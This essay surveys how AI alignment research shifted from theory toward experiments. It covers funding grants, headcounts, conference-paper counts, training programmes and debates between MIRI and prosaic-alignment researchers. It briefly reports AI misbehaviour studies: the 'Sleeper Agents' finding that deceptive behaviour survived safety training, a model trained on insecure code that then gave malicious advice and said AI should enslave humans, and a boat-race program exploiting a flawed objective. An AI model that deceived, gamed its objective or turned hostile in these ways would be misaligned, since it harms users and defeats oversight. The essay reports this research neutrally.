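MIRI, the main theory-first group, was small before large donors took an interest in alignment, and by its own account it could use only about twice its existing budget for its own work. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than it received, and planned to spend $1.8–2 million in 2016. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop putting extra time into fundraising and would spend any further money on prizes for solving open technical problems.

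### One funder's grants, 2016 to 2022

Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy funded both theory and experiments, mostly through general support grants. Recipients could spend this money on any of their work, so the grants are better evidence of which organisations Open Philanthropy trusted than of which research it preferred.

The largest grant, $30 million, went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) notes that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. The whole grant therefore can't be counted as money for prosaic alignment. The case for it depended on a partnership that put Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, on OpenAI's board, where he would help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought this would do more good than supporting any particular line of research. It expected that, if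 transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

MIRI's grants were also general support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, MIRI planned to spend that year's grant mostly on salaries.

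Universities received money for more specific purposes. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant to launch the centre, which the funder hoped would help establish AI safety as an academic field. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal to expand research and student training. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) covers technical research at a Canadian machine-learning institute.

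The newer groups mostly worked on machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* supported a nonprofit that does technical research and builds the field, and its *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* supported one that develops new research agendas. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes ARC's focus as techniques that could work in existing systems and scale to future ones.

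| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.56 million over 5 years | Launch of the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over 3 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million over 4 years | Research | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | MIRI (theory-first) | $3.75 million over 3 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
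| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2020 | MIRI | $7.70 million over 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11.96 million over 5 years | Research and student training | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | Redwood Research (empirical) | $9.42 million in four grants | General support | Open Philanthropy |
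| March 2022 | ARC (worst-case theory) | $265,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research | $10.7 million over 18 months | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | ARC | $1.25 million over 2 years | General support | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.16 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2022 | FAR AI | $625,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |

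The three grants to MIRI in the table total $14.1 million. The last was the largest in MIRI's history, according to MIRI (2020). Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the last grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had partnered with Open Philanthropy.

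Open Philanthropy had not become much more enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount of funding by combining its members' judgments. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private.

The clearest change in funding came in 2021 and 2022, when one funder gave Redwood $20.1 million, more than it had given MIRI since 2016. It gave ARC only $1.5 million. Its grants don't show a sudden move away from theory in 2016 or 2017. These figures cover only that funder's grants, not everything each group had to spend.

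### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (February 2025) invited proposals for technical safety research. It set aside about $40 million to award over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups, marking some as favourites and warning that proposals in others would face a high bar.

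| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending models | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Theorists could apply most easily under "trust from first principles". Its two areas were estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which ARC had been working on, and the theory of what networks tend to learn and how they generalise. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide to the call, says experiments are usually the more sensible way to answer questions about today's models, but makes an exception for questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as how a model behaves across every possible input. Applicants had to check that real networks didn't commonly violate their theoretical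 claims.

Open Philanthropy set stricter terms for work closer to agent foundations. It said it might fund research on the nature of agency, but warned that the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones. It had similar reservations about entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence, though it offered planning grants of three or six months to help people develop them.

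About four of the 21 areas were mainly theoretical or conceptual, counting both high-bar areas under "alternative approaches". Yet Open Philanthropy shared much of the theorists' concern. It expected many current techniques to break down as AI became far more capable, and thought a lasting solution seemed to require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It was willing to fund a theory of trained networks but was much less confident about funding a theory of ideal agents.

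Theorists did get some of its money that year. Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory* lists a three-year, $1.65 million grant to Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas, made in May 2025. That is as much as MIRI spent in all of 2015.

The call helped raise the technical safety team's giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter explains that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable. The field had useful lines of research to pursue but now lacked money and people.

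### What the totals include

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November, and its giving has since grown much faster. Its president reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. By comparison, AI Impacts estimated that the whole field spent perhaps $6.6 million in 2016.

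These totals are much larger than spending on alignment research because they cover technical AI safety, security and field-building, such as training and recruiting people. The technical safety team's $46 million is a little over a quarter of the total for 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* used a narrower category, technical alignment and oversight, and put Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding at about $12 million. None of these figures separates funding for theory from funding for experiments.

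A commitment can also cover several years, as Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two. Even so, the growth is large, and other funders have also supported empirical groups. FAR.AI received $625,000 from Open Philanthropy at the end of 2022. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the group secured more than $30 million in commitments from several backers in 2025.

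### What AI companies spend

AI companies' own spending on alignment is harder to trace, because most of it goes on staff and computing power within larger research programmes. OpenAI, for example, promised its Superalignment team a share of its computing power rather than a budget. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in its own alignment and safety research.

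The amounts are clearer when companies pay outsiders. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. These grants are too small and selective to show how much the companies spend internally, or how they divide that spending between theory and experiments.

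Philanthropic funding also depends on the companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several major funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, safety research could lose this funding just as the companies cut their own budgets.

### New money for theory

The Alignment Project is the clearest sign that funders want a broader range of research. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, when it awarded its first grants, it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several public bodies among the other backers.

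UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, as well as experiments. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* organises the institute's questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that specialists can find problems that suit them.

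In one of the projects, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a different way to train neural networks. Today's methods make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their method should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from simple but misaligned ones. MIRI's private research also looked for a form of optimisation that people could understand, but the Stanford team is keeping neural networks and will test its method on them at a meaningful scale.

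In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to study how an AI adapts to its users and what it should remember or forget. Both projects are theoretical, but neither starts from MIRI's idealised reasoner.

Britain also funds more formal mathematics through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a government research agency. The programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification.

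The largest single investment is a private grant of $160 million, which Coefficient Giving awarded in 2026 to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and later ran AISI's alignment research. The grant was Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The guaranteed part alone is more than seven times the total of MIRI's three grants in the table.

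Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments and to automate much of the work. Its founders argue that no large organisation focuses on alignment theory, and that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They hope to prove that some training methods become safe given enough time and data, if training meets certain assumptions, but they don't expect to prove this for actual neural networks. They also think theory has become easier to automate, because AI can now do serious mathematics and a proof is a good check on a result.

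### Do funders prefer work that is easy to judge?

Empirical research might have grown partly because funders can assess it more easily. An experiment produces a measurement, while it might take years to tell whether a new theory of agency is useful. In 2016, Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, and in its 2025 call it admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew.

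Staff time makes the problem worse. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that when Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. If time is scarcer than money, a funder will care about:

good done per hour of assessment = (good done per dollar × size of grant) / hours needed

If an experimental proposal takes 20 hours to assess and a theoretical one takes 100, and both are for $1 million, the theoretical one must do five times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time. If the theoretical proposal is for $5 million instead, it only has to do the same amount of good per dollar as the experimental one. A funder could therefore neglect small theoretical projects without being biased against theory.

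Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year partly because it thought MIRI would increase the supply of researchers who think carefully about AI safety, without drawing them away from places where they might do more good, such as leading AI companies. It also considered MIRI "shovel-ready", as an organisation that already worked only on this problem and had room for more money. None of these reasons required the ability to judge a theorem. Coefficient Giving says that much of its early money went to training programmes and young research centres, which were free to try different approaches. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The first full programme had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100.

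This answer explains why a funder with doubts about MIRI would still support it, and MIRI's later grants are good evidence that a group could get funding even if its work was hard to evaluate. But training more researchers doesn't ensure they will study a wide range of problems, particularly if the grants they apply for afterwards favour experiments. Apart from ease of evaluation, Open Philanthropy already thought in 2016 that safety research was most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge work on AI capabilities.

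The recent theory grants suggest that funders can also deal with the problem by judging the people. Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. It approved $10 million in only 12 days for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist. The Logic reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematicians to the Bay Area for a semester to work with AI developers. Judging people is quick and may work well for researchers with strong reputations. It is less helpful to an unknown researcher with an unusual theory, because someone at the funder would still need enough time and expertise to assess the theory itself.

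## Who does alignment research now

At the end of 2016, about a dozen people outside universities worked on technical AI safety, and seven of them were research fellows at MIRI. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated the total at about 620 full-time equivalents, eight of them in agent foundations groups.

### Counting people

McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, estimated from their websites how many people worked at each, and fitted a curve to the totals since 2010. The curve shows the field growing by 21 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over three and a half years. Recent growth looks faster, at 27 percent a year between his 2022 estimate of about 300 people and his later estimate of 620, though part of the increase may come from organisations he missed the first time.

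He marks MIRI's research team as closed. MIRI now appears on his separate list of non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group of five. That leaves three groups under agent foundations:

CORAL (2) + Dovetail (5) + Orthogonal (1) = 8
8 / 620 ≈ 1.3 percent

Including the four people at ARC, which he classes as theoretical, brings the share to 1.9 percent. So about as many people work on agent foundations now as MIRI employed in 2016, while hundreds of others have joined the field to do other work.

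McAleese's count is rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told him that his figure of 10 for the centre was far too low and suggested 18. The researcher also complained that the list covers only organisations that call themselves safety organisations, so it misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. The list also has at least one overcount, since Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

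McAleese also gives each organisation a single category, so theorists in larger groups may not be counted as theorists. All 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute count as evaluators, for example, although its alignment team does theoretical work.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each research agenda, regardless of employer. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and most of their estimates are wide ranges.

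| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting a model by training it on judgments of its outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding: splitting a network's activity into readable features | 50–100 |
| Asymptotic guarantees: proofs that a safety method works given enough data and training | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations, ARC's programme | 1–10 |
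| The learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme | 3 |

The eight theoretical agendas with headcount estimates total between 14 and 73 people. The true number could be lower, because some people work on several agendas, or higher, because there is no estimate for agent foundations itself. Even 73 is fewer than the lowest estimate for reverse engineering alone.

The two counts differ most over AI companies. McAleese counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Arb Research counts more than 500 people in iterative alignment because it includes the teams that turn a raw language model into a usable product. Whether those people do alignment research depends partly on the definition, since the same training makes the product more useful. If they are included, the theorists' share is even smaller. Yet Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up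 less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies.

More people work on alignment theory in the broader sense than either count of agent foundations researchers suggests. AI Safety Tracker, an events listing, advertised a five-day meeting in Berkeley in August 2026 for more than 100 researchers interested in mathematical approaches to alignment. The programme covered the mathematics of how networks learn and ways for people to supervise stronger AI, as well as agent foundations. Many attendees would be machine learning theorists, like Christiano.

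### Counting papers

A second way to measure the field is by its publications. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety or one of three other classes, such as fairness or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 areas.

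In 2019 it found 9 safety papers, or 0.3 percent of those accepted. The number rose to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, when safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. The conferences grew more than fourfold over the same period, which explains only a small part of the increase.

| Area | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of the 2,328 safety papers |
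|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 9 | 0.4% |

The figure for agent foundations is close to the 1.3 percent in McAleese's count, but conference papers are a poor measure of how much theory research is done. Much of it appears in workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which the data leave out. The classifier was given only abstracts, so it might also have labeled a theorem about learning under uncertainty as ordinary machine learning.

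Arb Research's reviewers included blog posts. Their page *Theory* lists 65 pieces of work from 2025 across nine theoretical agendas, including 10 on agent foundations. The reviewers also list 44 pieces on sparse coding and 33 on reverse engineering. The lists are selective, but theorists clearly write a good deal that never reaches a conference.

Conference paper counts also understate some experimental work. They include only nine papers on control, although Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the largest AI companies all work on it. So the counts of 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations don't measure the ratio of effort between the two fields, but the gap is too large for uncounted blog posts to explain all of it.

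### Four careers

Christiano had rejected machine-learning approaches before he argued for prosaic alignment. When asked in 2021 about his main research mistake, he said that in 2012–2014 he had dismissed imitation learning, in which an AI learns to copy people, and given up on machine-learning approaches altogether. He noticed the mistake only when he tried to write down more carefully why he thought those approaches were doomed.

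He told TIME that his natural advantage was in theoretical research, and that he spent four years on empirical work at OpenAI largely because empirical alignment was undeveloped and he could help start it. He had not concluded that theory had failed. When he returned to theory in 2021, many of his collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic, which gave him less reason to stay at OpenAI.

Christiano hoped to double ARC's staff every year or two and said he would be surprised if he wanted to stop before it reached ten people. McAleese counted four people there in 2025. ARC had also started a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities, which became the independent organisation METR in 2023. This experimental offshoot had 31 people by McAleese's count, nearly eight times as many as the theory group.

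In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that role he stays out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

Dario Amodei stayed in the prosaic camp when he left OpenAI at the end of 2020. OpenAI said at the time that he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. That project became Anthropic.

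Jessica Taylor moved from machine learning back towards theory. She officially led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, but by her own account she spent most of that time on other things, including logical induction and the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links to her explanation of the motivation for HRAD, the older programme.

Taylor later gave several reasons for the lack of progress on the machine-learning agenda. She had chosen its problems because they seemed important and might be solvable, but she had no strong intuition that anyone could solve them. She also preferred theoretical work, which did not suit these problems. It was unclear whether anyone could even state a problem such as giving an AI goals about the outside world in mathematical terms, whereas a researcher working on logical uncertainty could recognise a good mathematical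 answer. She nevertheless advised newcomers with a machine-learning background to look at Christiano's problems and those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as well as MIRI's two agendas, and then to form their own view of the whole problem.

Evan Hubinger has moved in both directions, from OpenAI to MIRI and then, in January 2023, to Anthropic. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he said the move did not reflect any substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. He thought that "things are heating up", that large language models were becoming quite scary, and that working closer to them would improve both his theoretical and empirical research. He accepted that Anthropic's capabilities work did harm by increasing competition between companies, but he was pessimistic enough about the risk from AI to think such a gamble could make sense. He stayed affiliated with MIRI, which he criticized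 mainly for hiring too few researchers.

Hubinger now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. MATS's *Evan Hubinger* gives one example of his theoretical work, a paper on how training can produce a system with goals of its own, and one of his experimental work, "Sleeper Agents", in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. A count that classified people by employer would record him as a theorist until the end of 2022 and an interpretability researcher since then, though neither label describes him well.

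### What newcomers learn to work on

Someone entering the field today is likely to start with whatever an experienced researcher will supervise. The training programme MATS led 48 of the safety papers in the conference data, more than any other organisation. It groups its fellows into streams, each built around a mentor's research agenda, so its choice of mentors largely determines what the fellows study.

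MATS's *Winter 2024* describes a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors, working on subjects such as interpretability, evaluations and control. The cohort a year later had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors. For that cohort, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows. MATS used an independent advisory board to help choose the mentors, and deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. In a field of several hundred people, a decision like that can noticeably change how much work each subject gets.

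Most of the papers that MATS associates with the cohort are experiments on language models. In one of the most cited, a MATS fellow and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The finding matters for alignment because it suggests that a model can generalize broadly from narrow training. A small team could discover this without first having a theory to explain it.

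The programme has become very competitive. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of its admissions, reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. Selection for interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while selection for control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and the ability to work with people.

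Results from three cohorts suggest that the admissions process rewarded programming ability more than it should have. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one on a standard coding test 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to how well mentors later rated their work. This may be partly because everyone admitted had a fairly good score, which makes any relation harder to see. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

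MATS has a separate theory track, which accepts people from mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics if they can show that they have done hard formal work. Of the first 19 streams in its *Stream overview* for winter 2026, six are empirical and two are theoretical, and the rest are in areas such as security, policy and biosecurity. The sample is small, but theory is better represented in it than in the headcounts or the conference papers.

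MATS's timetable suits experiments better than theory. The main research phase in winter 2025 lasted ten weeks, long enough to train a model and measure what changed. Theory fellows must also produce a paper, a report or a formal result by the end, but MATS says theoretical work usually takes longer and expects many of them to keep refining theirs afterwards. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS's *Winter 2026* reports that about 80 percent of recent applicants got it.

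## How far the turn was a reaction to the theorists

Several of the people who chose prosaic alignment in 2016 decided against agent foundations and gave their reasons in writing. Newcomers to alignment today mostly learn experimental work from a mentor, and few have had to make that decision first. The turn has three plausible explanations, and each may apply to different people.

There are three possible explanations for the turn to prosaic alignment. Researchers may have examined the theorists' demand for a theory of reasoning and rejected it. The success of deep learning may have drawn people towards it, including those who had never heard of that demand. Or AI companies may have hired alignment researchers for work the companies could use.

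| Explanation | What to expect if it is mostly right |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the theorists | People who change direction name the theorists' view and argue against it |
| Success of deep learning | Growth follows technical milestones and includes people with no link to the dispute |
| Company hiring | Growth is concentrated in companies and in work that improves their products |

### People who named MIRI's view and rejected it

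The best evidence for a reaction comes from 2016 and 2017. Christiano's essay named MIRI and rejected its claim that prosaic alignment was infeasible. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations would help with deep learning, and Dewey gave HRAD about a 10 percent chance of helping significantly.

Christiano was blunter in his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts. He said that MIRI dismissed several of his ideas for checking trained networks because they missed "the real essence of the problem", and he wanted to know how MIRI had established that the problem had such an essence. He thought there had been hardly any serious candidate solutions that could have failed. He had worked on many technical problems that seemed hopeless at first but that people solved after ten years of effort. He gave at least a one in three chance that researchers could solve alignment on paper in advance,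 and thought MIRI's figure was close to zero. So he rejected MIRI's pessimism, but he was more hopeful about theory than MIRI was.

Others have since made similar statements. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner denied being an "Eliezer-style doomer" and called alignment "an ML problem". The same year, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sketched a way to avoid catastrophe that he admitted lacked the "security mindset" Yudkowsky asks for. Its measures could work, but it was easy to name ways they could fail. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) argues that Yudkowsky's near-certainty of an AI takeover does not hold up to scrutiny, and raises the concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the issue less credible.

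Some of the doubt came from the theorists' own side. In the discussion under Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the field, an early contributor to agent foundations wrote that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI that people are now developing, but still loved it as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

These statements show that people still reject MIRI's view and give reasons for doing so, but they came too late to have started the turn. Most of them are also about how likely disaster is, and someone can think MIRI far too pessimistic about that and still want a theory, as Christiano did.

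### Pragmatic AI Safety

Researchers in academic machine learning attacked the theorists' standard more directly. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, published a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety". They wrote that older approaches centred on mathematics and theory had studied "strictly futuristic risks" without making much progress. They added that deep learning is hard to describe in the precise, universal way that some of these approaches aimed for.

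They objected most to research that imagines a superintelligence and asks how to prove it completely safe. Such proofs, they thought, would be very hard to get for deep learning systems. Nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent, so researchers can hardly tell whether they are making progress. Researchers also tend to assume a single AI working against humanity, when several AIs might restrain one another. This research does little for the safety culture of the people who will build powerful AI, and it would leave policymakers without tested measures in a crisis.

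One reason for the theorists' high standard is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. An AI that pushes hard enough on a flawed objective will find the flaws, as the program in the boat race did. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted this, but they thought the strongest versions of the law implied that no goal could ever direct a powerful AI safely. As a counterexample, they gave large companies, which pursue profit relentlessly but in many societies do not have rival executives killed, because governments restrain them. On this view, how capable an AI is matters less than how capable it is compared with the systems checking it.

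They conceded that people should not expect to restrain one system far more intelligent than all the others, and that AIs might collude. But a single overwhelming AI is close to what MIRI's leaders expect, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already expect a more even balance of power.

Since they thought perfection was unattainable, Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to reduce the risk step by step. They called an improvement from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent safe "highly valuable". If these figures are the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and the chance never changes, the average wait for one is:

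1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 years
1 / (1 − 0.9999) = 10,000 years

Yudkowsky would object to the assumption that the chance never changes. He expects the danger to jump once AI becomes capable enough. If he is right, a good record up to that point is little help in predicting the following year.

Their own programme borrowed the habits of machine-learning research. Researchers would break long-term goals into small problems, measure progress on each and persuade anonymous reviewers that the work was worthwhile. They would also have to show that a method improved safety without making AI more capable in general. For example, networks that classify images better also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar ones, so a researcher can appear to make progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But if that trend continued, even a perfect classifier would rate an unfamiliar image as stranger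 than a familiar one only about 88 percent of the time, so doing better would require work on detecting unfamiliar images specifically.

This requirement put them at odds with much of prosaic alignment too. They criticised training on human preferences because people prefer smarter models, so the training also makes models more capable. They also thought the safety community had put too much effort into reinforcement learning. They wanted the field to diversify its research, as investors diversify their holdings, and presented their approach as an addition to existing ones. A commenter who worked on interpretability doubted the comparison. He or she argued that investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation, but people trying to prevent a catastrophe care only about how likely it is, so it could be right to concentrate on the most promising approach.

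"Pragmatic AI Safety" is therefore a reaction to both the theorists and the AI companies. The success of deep learning also influenced it a good deal. The series opens by comparing AlexNet, an image network trained on two graphics chips ten years earlier, with models that needed thousands of them.

### The charge of fatalism

Some critics have gone further and said that the theorists' standard leads to despair. In November 2021 MIRI published a discussion in which Yudkowsky said that most work in the field seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied with an analogy in which the founders of cancer research decide that experiments on cells could never lead to a cure, and that only a very advanced mathematical model would do. They then find the model too hard to build and announce that curing cancer is impossible. Shimi thought this was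 roughly MIRI's position on alignment, and that MIRI had never given a good argument that prosaic alignment was impossible.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that Shimi was treating a complaint about the whole field as a contest between theory and machine learning. Bensinger believed Yudkowsky thought that nobody's work, including MIRI's, had made much difference compared with the size of the problem. He denied that MIRI had contempt for experiments, and pointed out that it employed Hubinger, whose work Shimi had praised. He also defended voicing this complaint about the field openly, since he thought many scientific fields are unhealthy partly because of social pressure not to admit that they are in a bad state.

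Another participant suggested a different analogy, in which Yudkowsky is worried about ageing and people who say they agree with him keep proposing treatments for cancer. Others distinguished "impossible" from "doomed", since people may be unlikely to solve a solvable problem in time. Shimi conceded that he had written in frustration and stated impressions as facts. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other people's research was worthless, but now thought Yudkowsky meant only that it wasn't bringing a solution significantly closer.

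A month later Bensinger published *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), for readers he considered too gloomy. He calls alignment "just a technical problem" and observes that it is hard to prove no clever solution exists. Christiano had used the same argument against MIRI five years earlier.

Bensinger's answer is convincing about what MIRI believed, because a person can hold a severe standard, think the field is failing to meet it and still not consider the problem hopeless. His answer is less convincing about how MIRI affected other people. Shimi had mentored three people who wrongly believed they needed advanced mathematics to do anything useful, and he reported that MIRI's attitude had repelled many machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry in 2016. If Shimi and Open Philanthropy were right, the theorists'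 manner kept some people out of alignment, so it may have delayed the growth of prosaic alignment as well as provoking some of it.

The charge has since broadened. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, an episode in which Shapira discusses the essay with MIRI's Harlan Stewart, treats "inevitability" as a straw man. That criticism is fair if Amodei had MIRI in mind, because MIRI is campaigning for governments to halt frontier AI development, which would make no sense if its leaders thought nothing could prevent a catastrophe.

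### Growth from outside the dispute

Even the early evidence for a reaction is mixed. MIRI started its own machine-learning agenda six months before Christiano's essay, so people could take deep learning seriously without turning against the theorists. Christiano's main premise was also a forecast about AI. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that his solution might be useless, apart from any shared subproblems, if AGI did not come from methods like the current ones.

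He also told AI Impacts that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's view or even understood where it came from, and that most found it "kind of incomprehensible". They held the much simpler view that developers would try many things, run into problems and probably solve them. People with this view had never seriously considered the theorists' demand, so they did not have to reject it.

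Some of the work that brought academics into the field avoided open discussion of existential risk. In 2021 Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a list of research areas for academics. Hendrycks and Woodside later explained that many of these readers were not ready for such a discussion. A reader could start working on one of the listed problems without learning that anyone thought solving it required a theory of ideal reasoning.

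Conference papers provide the clearest evidence that most of the growth came from outside. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences had a known safety organisation, AI company or safety funder behind them. In 2026 the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available:

2019: 5 / 9 ≈ 56 percent
2026: 150 / 954 ≈ 16 percent
share of the growth with no such link: (804 − 4) / (954 − 9) ≈ 85 percent

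The share for 2019 is imprecise because there were so few papers. The researchers who compiled the data estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. An academic with no such link may still have read Yudkowsky and disagreed, but it is much less likely that hundreds of them chose their subject for that reason.

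The timing of the turn fits the success of deep learning better than a reaction to the theorists. About 95 percent of the safety papers accepted since 2019 appeared in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. FAR.AI's *AI in 2025* describes an "explosion of interest in alignment work" since the group's first alignment workshop, held a few months after that release. More than 300 people attended the December 2025 workshop.

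Companies have hired many alignment staff, but this explains less of the growth in papers. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the conference papers since 2019, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, or about a tenth of the total. These counts understate the companies' work because they publish much of their research elsewhere, but their hiring can't directly account for most of the academic papers.

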